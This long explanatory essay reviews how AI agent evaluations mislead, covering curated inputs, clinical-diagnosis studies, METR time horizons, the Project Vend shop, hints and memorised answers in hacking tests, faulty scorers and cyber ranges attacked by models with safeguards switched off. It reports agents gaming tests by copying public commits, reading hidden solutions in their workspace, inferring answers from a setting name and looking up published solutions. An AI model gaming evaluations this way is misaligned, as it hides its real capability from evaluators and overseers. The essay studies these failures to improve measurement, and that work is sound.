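Agents found the evidence 78.5% of the time in both conditions, so search cannot explain that drop. Once they had the evidence, they passed 92.9% of criteria with the full set of files and 78.6% with only the files the experts chose. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records that an agent needs to make sense of the evidence. A curated test can therefore understate an agent's ability, even when the curator is trying to help.

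In another task, "authority response", one expert's first selection of files lacked a document that all 14 criteria depended on. The researchers noticed only because they checked every selection before running the agents, and the expert then added the file. Without that check, they might have blamed the agents for failing an impossible task.

Hua and Lian also estimated how much a score depends on which expert builds the environment. On the same task, switching from one expert's files to the other's changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents.

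The missing document shows that the choice of expert can matter a great deal, but the 6.6-point average does not show how much it usually matters, because chance inflates it. The experts chose exactly the same files for three of the eight tasks, including the shelf-life assessment. Yet for that assessment, the pass rate was 3.3 points below the full-access score with one expert's files and about 10 points above it with the other's. This 13.3-point difference was the largest for any task, and because the files were identical, it must come from variation between the agents' runs. Such variation always pushes up an average of absolute differences, because absolute differences can't be negative. A rough calculation that treats every scored criterion as an independent draw gives an expected difference of 6 to 7 points even if the choice of expert has no effect.

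The experiment covers one drug company, and drug companies keep unusually long documents. Nobody changed any files while the agents worked. The agents could not ask a colleague where to look, which an employee would probably do first, and each run began with no memory of the company. An agent that had worked there for six months might search much better than these. Extending the study would be expensive mainly because of the experts, who accounted for about $13,000 of the $18,000 cost.

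### Patients who arrive as text

Medical exam questions are curated much like an expert's folder. Someone has already questioned the patient, ordered the tests and written down the findings that matter. Answering such questions well shows that a model can reason from a complete case, but a doctor usually has to gather the information first.

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested both skills in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making*. They used hospital records of 2,400 real patients, each with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis or pancreatitis. In one version, the model received all the relevant information at once. In the other, it started with the patient's history and had to request a physical examination, laboratory tests and scans before making a diagnosis.

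When given all the information, doctors correctly diagnosed 89% of a sample of cases and the best model 73%. When the models had to request information themselves, their average accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. The models also failed to follow diagnostic guidelines and struggled to interpret laboratory results, and their diagnoses could change when they received the same facts in a different order.

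Even the harder version gave the models some help, since the records contained only tests that the patients' own doctors had thought worth ordering. All the models were based on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence about today's systems. The study's design remains more useful because the same patients appear in both versions.

A chatbot used at home cannot order a scan and has to rely on what the user chooses to type. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment with 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read a medical scenario and had to name a condition that could explain it and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they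 liked, such as a search engine.

| | Condition identified | Right course of action chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models given the written case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model's help | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure, even though the model could identify a relevant condition 95% of the time.

The loss of about 60 points had several causes. Participants often left out important details when describing the symptoms. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, but many users did not include it in their final answer. At PharmaCo, an agent that found the right evidence usually finished the job. In this study, the user had to recognize the right suggestion among others and act on it, a step that a test of the model alone leaves out.

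Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, which is a cheaper way to test a chatbot. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results did not predict where people would fail. This fits what Seshadri and colleagues found with simulated shoppers. But the human participants were acting too. Someone with a real headache can check whether their neck is stiff, while a participant has only the written description. Newer models may also ask better questions, which would recover some of the loss even if their medical knowledge stayed the same.

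### Tasks that a program can score

When choosing tasks, test builders favor those that a program can check, because automated scoring is cheap and consistent. Such tasks also suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check. If developers train on checkable tasks and evaluators test on them, scores can rise faster than performance on other work.

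A task with checkable answers can still leave out the hard part of a job. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026) studies programs that predict when machines will fail. A common measure is how far off they are in predicting an engine's remaining life. Many researchers cap the correct answer, so that an engine with 300 flights left might count as having 125. The cap is reasonable for a mechanic, who does not care about the difference yet, but it removes difficult predictions from the score, because a new engine shows few signs of when it will fail. Chen and colleagues found that this convention alone can cut the reported error in half.

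Researchers built a test closer to real use. An agent had two hours to study data from some machines and write a prediction program, which the researchers then ran on machines the agent had never seen. They did this with 24 public datasets, covering equipment from bearings to wind turbines. Of 30 faithful implementations of published methods, only 6 beat the design that the strongest agent made for itself. So agents can still do well on a stricter test, and here it was mostly the published methods that failed to transfer. Still, nearly one in ten of the strongest agent's programs did worse than a simple baseline, which is a risk for a factory that installs one.

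### What a time horizon measures

The best-known summary of agents' progress is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

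To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. With $t$ for the human time, $h$ for the 50% horizon and $\beta$ for how sharply success falls with length, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When $t = h$, the probability of success is one half. If $\beta = 1$, the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon. For a user who needs reliability, the relevant horizon can therefore be much shorter than the headline figure.

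In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs for it. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rises roughly in proportion to that logarithm elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

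*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human times, which METR's original analysis treats as exact even when few people attempted a task or none succeeded. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore better established than claims about how many hours of work a given model can do.

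### Passing the tests and doing the job

Kwa and colleagues knew their tasks were tidier than most work, and rated them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether mistakes are hard to undo and whether the surroundings change while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of similar length, but improved at a similar pace on both. This suggests that progress isn't confined to tidy problems, but the evidence is limited because even their messiest tasks were tidier than many ordinary projects.

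Automated scoring can also miss flaws within a single task, as METR's comparison with maintainers showed. In an earlier study (2025), METR found a starker gap between test results and human review. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from real software projects and passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers examined the passing attempts and found none ready to merge without further work. The core function often worked, but the agent had neglected things like documentation and tests for the new code.

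These problems differ in how much they matter outside the test. Missing documentation is a good reason for a maintainer to reject a change, but it would not bother someone who needs a program to work only once.

### Longer horizons and harder judgments

In November 2026, METR updated its measurements with longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested.

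Models did less well when success was a matter of judgment. In one task, they designed an AI evaluation for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, states that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

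Agents are also improving at hard-to-score work, but nobody can yet say accurately how fast. METR has few such tasks, and scoring them takes expert time. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Timing several experts on a week-long task is expensive, but relying on estimates makes the 27-hour figure less certain than the earlier one-hour figure.

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which includes data on agents doing its own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. An average over all research work would hide that difference.

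In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used this and similar data from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real jobs. According to Faisal's account of Naam's figures, real-world horizons at an 80% success rate were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's estimates for comparable models, based on METR's trend, were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

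The direction of this finding is believable, but the ratios are shaky. Naam estimated the time horizons from the models' scores on a general index of benchmarks, rather than comparing METR's own measurements of the same models. The choice of 80% also matters a great deal, especially if some of the jobs that employees assign are impossible, as Naam's critics objected. If 15% are impossible whatever their length, and the rest follow the curve above with $\beta = 1$, the agent has to succeed on $0.80/0.85$, or about 94%, of the possible jobs to succeed on 80% of all jobs. That means odds of 16 to 1, so the 80% horizon shrinks from a quarter of $h$ to a sixteenth. The 50% horizon falls by only about 30%.

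OpenAI's 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours. That is about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, though the two figures may describe different models. A tenfold gap is large, but it amounts to only about a year of progress at METR's doubling rate if performance on real work improves equally fast. Naam argues that performance on real work improves more slowly and that the gap has been growing since June. The available data cover only a few months inside two companies, which is too little to settle the question.

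### A simulated shop and a real one

Vending machines offer a simple comparison between a simulated business and a real one. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of the company Andon Labs, created *Vending-Bench*, a test in which an agent runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. A formula determines sales from factors such as price and the day of the week. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in money and stock, compared with about $840 for the one human who tried. But every model had some runs in which it lost track of the business, for example by misunderstanding when a delivery would arrive.

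Andon Labs and Anthropic then put an agent in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the first phase and lost money. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". Customers in *Vending-Bench* could not message the shopkeeper to ask for a better price.

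Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent, Claudius, also got a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. A second agent acted as its chief executive, and a third designed merchandise. The business grew to three cities, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

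Making Claudius follow a procedure was one of the most useful changes. Before quoting a price or delivery date, it had to check both with its research tools. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. The chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after its arrival, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the chief executive shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

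It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because the tools, instructions and staffing changed as well. Anthropic also acknowledges that its employees, who were Claudius's customers, had begun to tire of pressing it for deals, which would have helped profits even if Claudius had not improved.

Some remaining failures arose in situations that a programmer building a simulated shop could add after hearing about them, but would probably not have thought of beforehand. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

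The real shop was also unrepresentative. Unlike most vending machine customers, its customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed trying to trick the shopkeeper, so a shop in an ordinary office might have been more profitable. But people delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from some of their worst decisions, and Claudius could not make purchases without a human check. After its own staff lost interest, Anthropic handed a machine to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* for a tougher test, and they found new ways to get things for free.

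## Oracle information: hints, pointers and known answers

The experts at PharmaCo chose which files an agent received, but the agent still had to work out what to do with them. Some tests also supply part of the solution. This is common in tests of hacking ability, where the full task is to find a vulnerability (a software flaw that an attacker can use) and then write an exploit (code or a series of steps that takes advantage of the flaw). If a test starts from a known flaw, the agent may not have to find it.

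An agent can get part of a solution in four ways. The evaluator can give it a hint, such as a description of the flaw, or can narrow the search by showing it only the code that contains the flaw. The agent can also look up the answer while it works, or the model may have learned the answer in training. Evaluators usually give hints and narrow searches on purpose, but they may not notice when an agent looks up an answer or remembers one.

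### A hint worth 80 points

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a hint can help an agent. The paper tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 published vulnerabilities in real software, using isolated rebuilds of the affected systems. The agent had a terminal, a web browser and web search, and made five attempts at each vulnerability. It succeeded at least once on 13 of the 15 (87%) when given the published description of the flaw, but on only one (7%) without it.

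The description probably helped the agent write exploits as well as find flaws. Without it, the agent still identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them. If the description had helped only with finding flaws, the agent should have exploited about 87% of those five, for an overall success rate of about $0.33 \times 0.87 \approx 29\%$. However, in some of the five cases the right flaw may have been one of several guesses, and the agent may never have followed it up.

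Both figures are valid, but for different attackers. The 87% applies to a criminal who reads the same public descriptions that the agent received and targets the many organizations that are slow to install security fixes. For someone looking for flaws that nobody has published, the relevant figure is 7%. This distinction is easily lost when the study is summarized. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), for example, gives only the 87% figure. It adds that in a follow-up study, teams of agents exploited vulnerabilities that had no published descriptions.

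The best models can now find and exploit software flaws without hints. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had the target's source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. It found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system, and wrote working exploits for both. The browser exploit took 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the test version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the public release.

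Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, also saw it find new flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* mentions widely used software and mobile devices among the targets. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber test, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's result, because the targets differed and Irregular's agents had no access to the public internet.

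### Showing a model where to look

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Within two days, Stanislav Fort, the founder and chief scientist of the security firm AISLE, argued that much cheaper models could do a lot of the same analysis.

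In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, found a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The OpenBSD flaw was subtler, and only one of the eight fully explained it. Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security work lies in the system around the model rather than the model itself.

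The models received the vulnerable function directly, often with a hint about what kind of error to consider. Fort acknowledged this as the test's main limitation and called the models' performance "an upper bound" on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. But Fort also argued that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search in much the same way.

AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities and can run on many different models. It has since advertised the system as matching Mythos at finding unknown flaws, though not at writing exploits. AISLE's *Your Security Shouldn't Depend on Someone Else's API* adds that a model with 4.7 billion parameters found the same flagship flaw when given "the right harness".

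Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) replied that finding the code was the hard part. Semgrep, which also sells security software, asked five models to find the flaws, giving them first the whole file and then only the vulnerable function. Each model had eight attempts. The table gives the results for the three leading commercial models. An attempt counts as a success if the model put the right function first and explained a substantial part of how the flaw worked.

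| Successes in eight attempts | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the model sees only one function, naming the right one is trivial, so the grading has to take its explanation into account. Even the whole-file version gave the model a lot of help, because an operating system has many thousands of files and Semgrep had picked the right one.

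These results support Semgrep on the difficulty of the search, but they do not refute Fort's point about scaffolds. Software can split a large program into functions and show every one to a cheap model. Whether this works depends on how many false alarms the model raises. Fort's original test could not measure this because it contained no fixed version of the vulnerable code. After a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD's corrected code, Fort tested seven models on both versions. They found the flaw in all 20 runs on the vulnerable code, but also reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs on the corrected code.

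To see why this matters, let $\pi$ be the share of functions that contain a flaw, $s$ the chance that the model reports a real flaw and $f$ the chance that it reports a flaw in safe code. The share of its reports that are correct is

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If an evaluator shows the model only a vulnerable function, $\pi = 1$ and false alarms are impossible. But in a program with 10,000 functions and one flaw, a model that always recognizes the flaw and wrongly reports only 1% of safe functions will produce about 100 false alarms for one correct report. The false-alarm rate in Fort's test was 68%, though it would probably be lower on ordinary functions, which look less like a known flaw than the corrected code does.

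A good system can filter out false alarms, for example by trying to trigger each reported flaw. AISLE's system seems to do this well, since Fort counts more than 180 vulnerabilities that people outside the company have confirmed. But AISLE used a range of models for that work, including Anthropic's, so the count does not show that a small model could have done it. Neither Fort nor Semgrep ran Mythos on the same tests, so the size of Mythos's advantage remains unmeasured.

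### Looking up the answer

An agent with internet access may be able to find the answer to its test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from SWE-bench Pro, a programming test built from changes to public software projects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a feature to OpenLibrary, an online library catalog. The task's name contained the identifier of the public change that had originally added the feature. The agent downloaded the project's public history, searched it for that change and copied the finished files.

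In another task from the same test, the agent didn't need the internet because the official solution and hidden tests were already in its workspace. It read them and checked that its own files matched the solution exactly.

Neither agent broke an explicit rule. A programmer who found an existing solution to a problem would be foolish not to use it. But a company usually assigns a task because no solution exists yet, so a score earned by copying does not measure how well the agent would do in deployment.

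Shao and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in 2,385 records of agents' work. The worst result was on Frontier Science, a test of scientific research tasks, where they found inflated scores in 67% of 494 passing runs. In most of these runs, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied from it. Several other tests had no such cases. The researchers used a language model to flag suspect runs. In a sample that people had also labeled, it missed 9 of 38 copied answers and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

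To measure the inflation, they subtracted the score without the shortcut from the score with it:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 out of 1, compared with 0.403 for the others. Shao and colleagues treat this difference as the effect of removing access to the answer. But the agents were not randomly assigned to find the paper, so other differences between the runs may explain some of the gap.

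The name of a setting in a test environment can leak information about the answer. In an OpenAI biology test, models had to predict which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some intermediate versions of Astra inferred that only one did, because a setting's name included "single_true". The final model scored 0%, so the clue did not inflate its result, but the leak contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test.

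Cutting off internet access prevents agents from looking up answers online, and OpenAI did this in ExploitGym, another test of writing exploits. But it also deprives agents of manuals and software packages that a real attacker could download. An evaluator can copy these into the test environment after checking that they don't contain the solution.

### Remembering the answer

An agent without internet access can still know the answer from training. ExploitBench contains 41 published flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The agent receives a description of each flaw, the code before and after the fix, and standard debugging tools, but no working exploit. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench as a test of developing exploits "given a vulnerability". The description and the fix are open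 hints, and an attacker could obtain both once the developers publish the fix.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second version of the test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this version contains 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently, all of them after the cutoff date of Astra's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the scores:

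| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | 100.0% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |

The two rows probably use different measures, so the 61-point drop in Astra's score may not be due to memory. On the original test, a model gets full credit for a flaw if it runs its own code on the target in any of five attempts, and partial credit for getting part of the way. Astra's perfect score therefore means that it fully succeeded at least once on every flaw. OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of running code. Astra's newer score of 39.0% is probably an average over individual attempts, because counting solved flaws out of 20 would give a multiple of 5%.

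If each attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.39)^5 \approx 92\%$$

On this assumption, the different measures explain nearly the whole drop. At the other extreme, Astra might succeed every time on 39% of the flaws and never on the rest, so five attempts would do no better than one. Real results fall between these extremes. The GPT-4 agent that Fang and colleagues tested succeeded on 40% of individual attempts and on 87% of flaws within five attempts. On SRE-Bench, a test of understanding programs without their source code, Sol's score rose only from 55.9% on one attempt to 68.7% within four. Memory could therefore account for anything from a few points of Astra's drop to most of it, and the newer flaws may also be harder.

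There is direct evidence that memory helped at least once. OpenAI reports that on one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same version of V8 and used that instead. ExploitBench gave it full credit, but ExploitGym would not have, because its grader also checks that the exploit uses the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym.

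This kind of recall helps a real attacker whose target runs outdated software, where old flaws still work, but it is much less useful against a system with every published fix installed. Astra did more than recall known flaws in the newer test, since it also found and used two that nobody had reported.

### When the scorer is broken

Software testers call a scorer a "test oracle". A faulty test oracle is a separate problem from oracle information, because it can give a high score to an agent that received no help.

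Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found such a fault while using *τ*-Bench, the customer-service test. The scorer checks whether the agent has left the shop's database in the right state, for example with the correct order canceled. It records the state the agent left, resets the database, carries out the official solution and compares the two results. This works the first time, but the scorer never restores the agent's version of the database.

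Chen's software scored each session again after it ended. By then the database contained the official solution, so the scorer was comparing the solution with itself. This gave a success rate of 94.3% across 4,320 sessions. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5%. The correction ranged from 24 to 34 points depending on the agent, and it changed which agent ranked first. The error affected only this second scoring, not the scores from *τ*-Bench's own software.

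Scorers can also understate what models can do. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws in software that runs JavaScript. OpenAI found that the test's public grader could not reliably tell which part of the code had caused a failure, which limited how high models could score. OpenAI added a second agent to investigate the cause and reported the problem to the test's maintainer.

Removing an agent's hints does not fix a broken scorer, so evaluators have to test the scorer itself, for instance by submitting an empty answer and a known correct one. Shao and colleagues found a test that gave full marks to an empty submission. Chen planted 63 faults in scoring software, and eight checks caught 56 of them. None of the checks could detect a scorer that was too lenient about numbers.

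### When a hint is fair and how to measure its worth

A hint, like a map of a company's network, is fair if the actor the evaluator is worried about would also have it.

| Information given to the agent | Fair for | Unfair for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published description of a flaw | An attacker whose target has not installed the fix | An attacker looking for unpublished flaws |
| Source code | Anyone attacking open-source software | A stranger attacking software whose code is secret |
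| The one function with an undiscovered flaw | An attacker whose own tools had singled it out | An attacker starting from the whole program |

In the last case, an evaluator who wants to account for the attacker's tools should run them, because picking the function by hand assumes that the tools would have found it every time.

Evaluators can measure how much a hint helps by running the agent with and without it, much as OpenAI did with its two cubes. In the study by Fang and colleagues, the description raised the agent's success rate by 80 points, from 7% to 87%. Fifteen tasks are few, but the result is too lopsided to be chance. If the one flaw the agent exploited without the description was among the 13 it exploited with it, the description changed the outcome for 12 flaws and helped every time. If the description made no real difference, the chance of all 12 going the same way would be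 about 1 in 2,000.

Reporting both scores also lets readers adjust the result for the attackers they expect. If a share $q$ of attackers would have the hint, the expected success rate is

$$q\,S_{\text{with}} + (1-q)\,S_{\text{without}}$$

With Fang and colleagues' figures and $q = 0.25$, this gives 27%.

How much a hint helps also depends on the model, so evaluators have to measure it for each one. In Semgrep's FreeBSD test, seeing only the vulnerable function raised GPT-5.4's success rate by 75 percentage points but did not raise Gemini's. A model that can find the flaw without help would also gain nothing from the hint.

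Evaluators can withhold a hint or disconnect the internet, but they cannot easily remove one memory from a model, so they have to use different tasks, which may be easier or harder than the originals. They can limit this problem by comparing flaws published shortly before the model's training cutoff with those published shortly after, scoring both groups the same way. If the two groups are similar in difficulty, a sharp drop in scores after the cutoff would suggest that the model relied on memory.

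## Cyber ranges without defenders

In the hacking tests described so far, nobody was trying to stop the agent. A company under attack may have a security team that notices unusual activity, cuts off infected machines and changes stolen passwords. Test builders usually leave this team out because people are expensive to use for dozens of runs and don't react the same way each time. The omission mattered less when models could not finish simulated attacks on company networks, but in 2026 they began to do so.

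### From single puzzles to whole networks

The simplest hacking test is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF. The agent gets a small target with a deliberate weakness and proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. In a cyber range, the agent has to link many steps across several machines and recover when a step fails. The builders usually plant a route to the goal, so the agent can expect a solution to exist, as in a CTF. In a test on real software, nobody plants a flaw, and the agent may spend hours looking for one that doesn't exist.

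| Test | What the builders supply | What they usually leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capture-the-flag task | One small target with a planted weakness | Other machines, users and defenders |
| Cyber range | A network, hacking tools and often a planted route | Users, defenders and the clutter of a real company |
| Real software or hardware | A genuine product and a checkable goal | The network and the people around the product |

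High scores on short puzzles only partly carry over to networks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, on its first attempt. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave the same model about eight hours on a practice network of 15 machines, where it captured 14 of 27 flags. In another run it seemed to capture 19, but the researchers found that it had looked up published solutions, and they could verify only 14.

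### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a range called The Last Ones to test agents on whole attacks. An attack on its simulated corporate network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal data from a protected database, and the agent starts with a standard set of hacking tools and some more specialized ones.

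AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos was the first model to complete the range The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos also succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level CTF tasks, which test one skill at a time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the range, in 2 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, a difference of one completion is very weak evidence that Mythos is better at the range.

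It is hard to judge how much harm an average of 22 steps represents, because an intruder who gets two-thirds of the way through a real network may or may not have found something worth stealing.

The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded from the three successes that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The Decoder reported the same limits for GPT-5.5.

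The missing defenders and tools clearly made the range easier than a well-run company. The missing penalty for alerts is harder to interpret. An agent with no reason to avoid detection will probably trigger many alerts, and a security team would catch many of those runs. But the same agent might trigger fewer alerts if its instructions told it to stay hidden.

Failures on a range can be ambiguous too. Neither Mythos nor GPT-5.5 could complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

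### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a much harder range with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists controls including a dedicated computer for administrators, protected internal traffic and software that blocks suspicious activity on the machines. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI told the agent to gain administrative control of the research section but gave it no guidance on how to do so.

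| | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. At the 95% confidence level, twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which is still far above the rate any model had achieved on The Last Ones in the spring.

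Many headlines gave the time as five hours, but that was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage also contrasted this with the five months it took to build the range, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares making a test with passing it. Nobody has published a time for human experts attacking the same range.

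The lack of a planted route matters more than the speed. In The Last Ones, the builders knew a route existed because they had put it there, which is a mild form of oracle information. In Zero Energy, the models had to find their own route. AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

### What the caveats take away

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which make a deployed model refuse to help with an attack. OpenAI reports that, with safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A member of the public with an ordinary account would therefore struggle to repeat AISI's result. The result is still valid evidence of what the model can do, and it applies to anyone who can use the model without those refusals, such as a thief who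 steals the weights. OpenAI also gives approved security professionals a version with fewer refusals and monitors their use of it.

AISI meant the agents to begin outside the company's network, with no login details, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9 reports that AISI treats the test as one of "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold. The result is therefore poor evidence that the models can break in from outside, but good evidence about what they can do afterward. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same access and failed every time, so the error alone did not make the range easy. The next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting points separately.

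The protective software on each machine worked automatically, but no person or AI investigated or responded to its alerts. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature did not work well inside a simulation, and the machines lacked security fixes from September 2026 onward. All of this made the attack easier. Because the goal was narrow, the runs don't show whether the models could have kept their access or done damage.

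Zero Energy also differs from a real company's network in ways that could make it easier or harder to attack. It is small, has no cloud services and has no employees using it. A larger network is harder to explore, but its forgotten accounts and old machines give an intruder more ways in.

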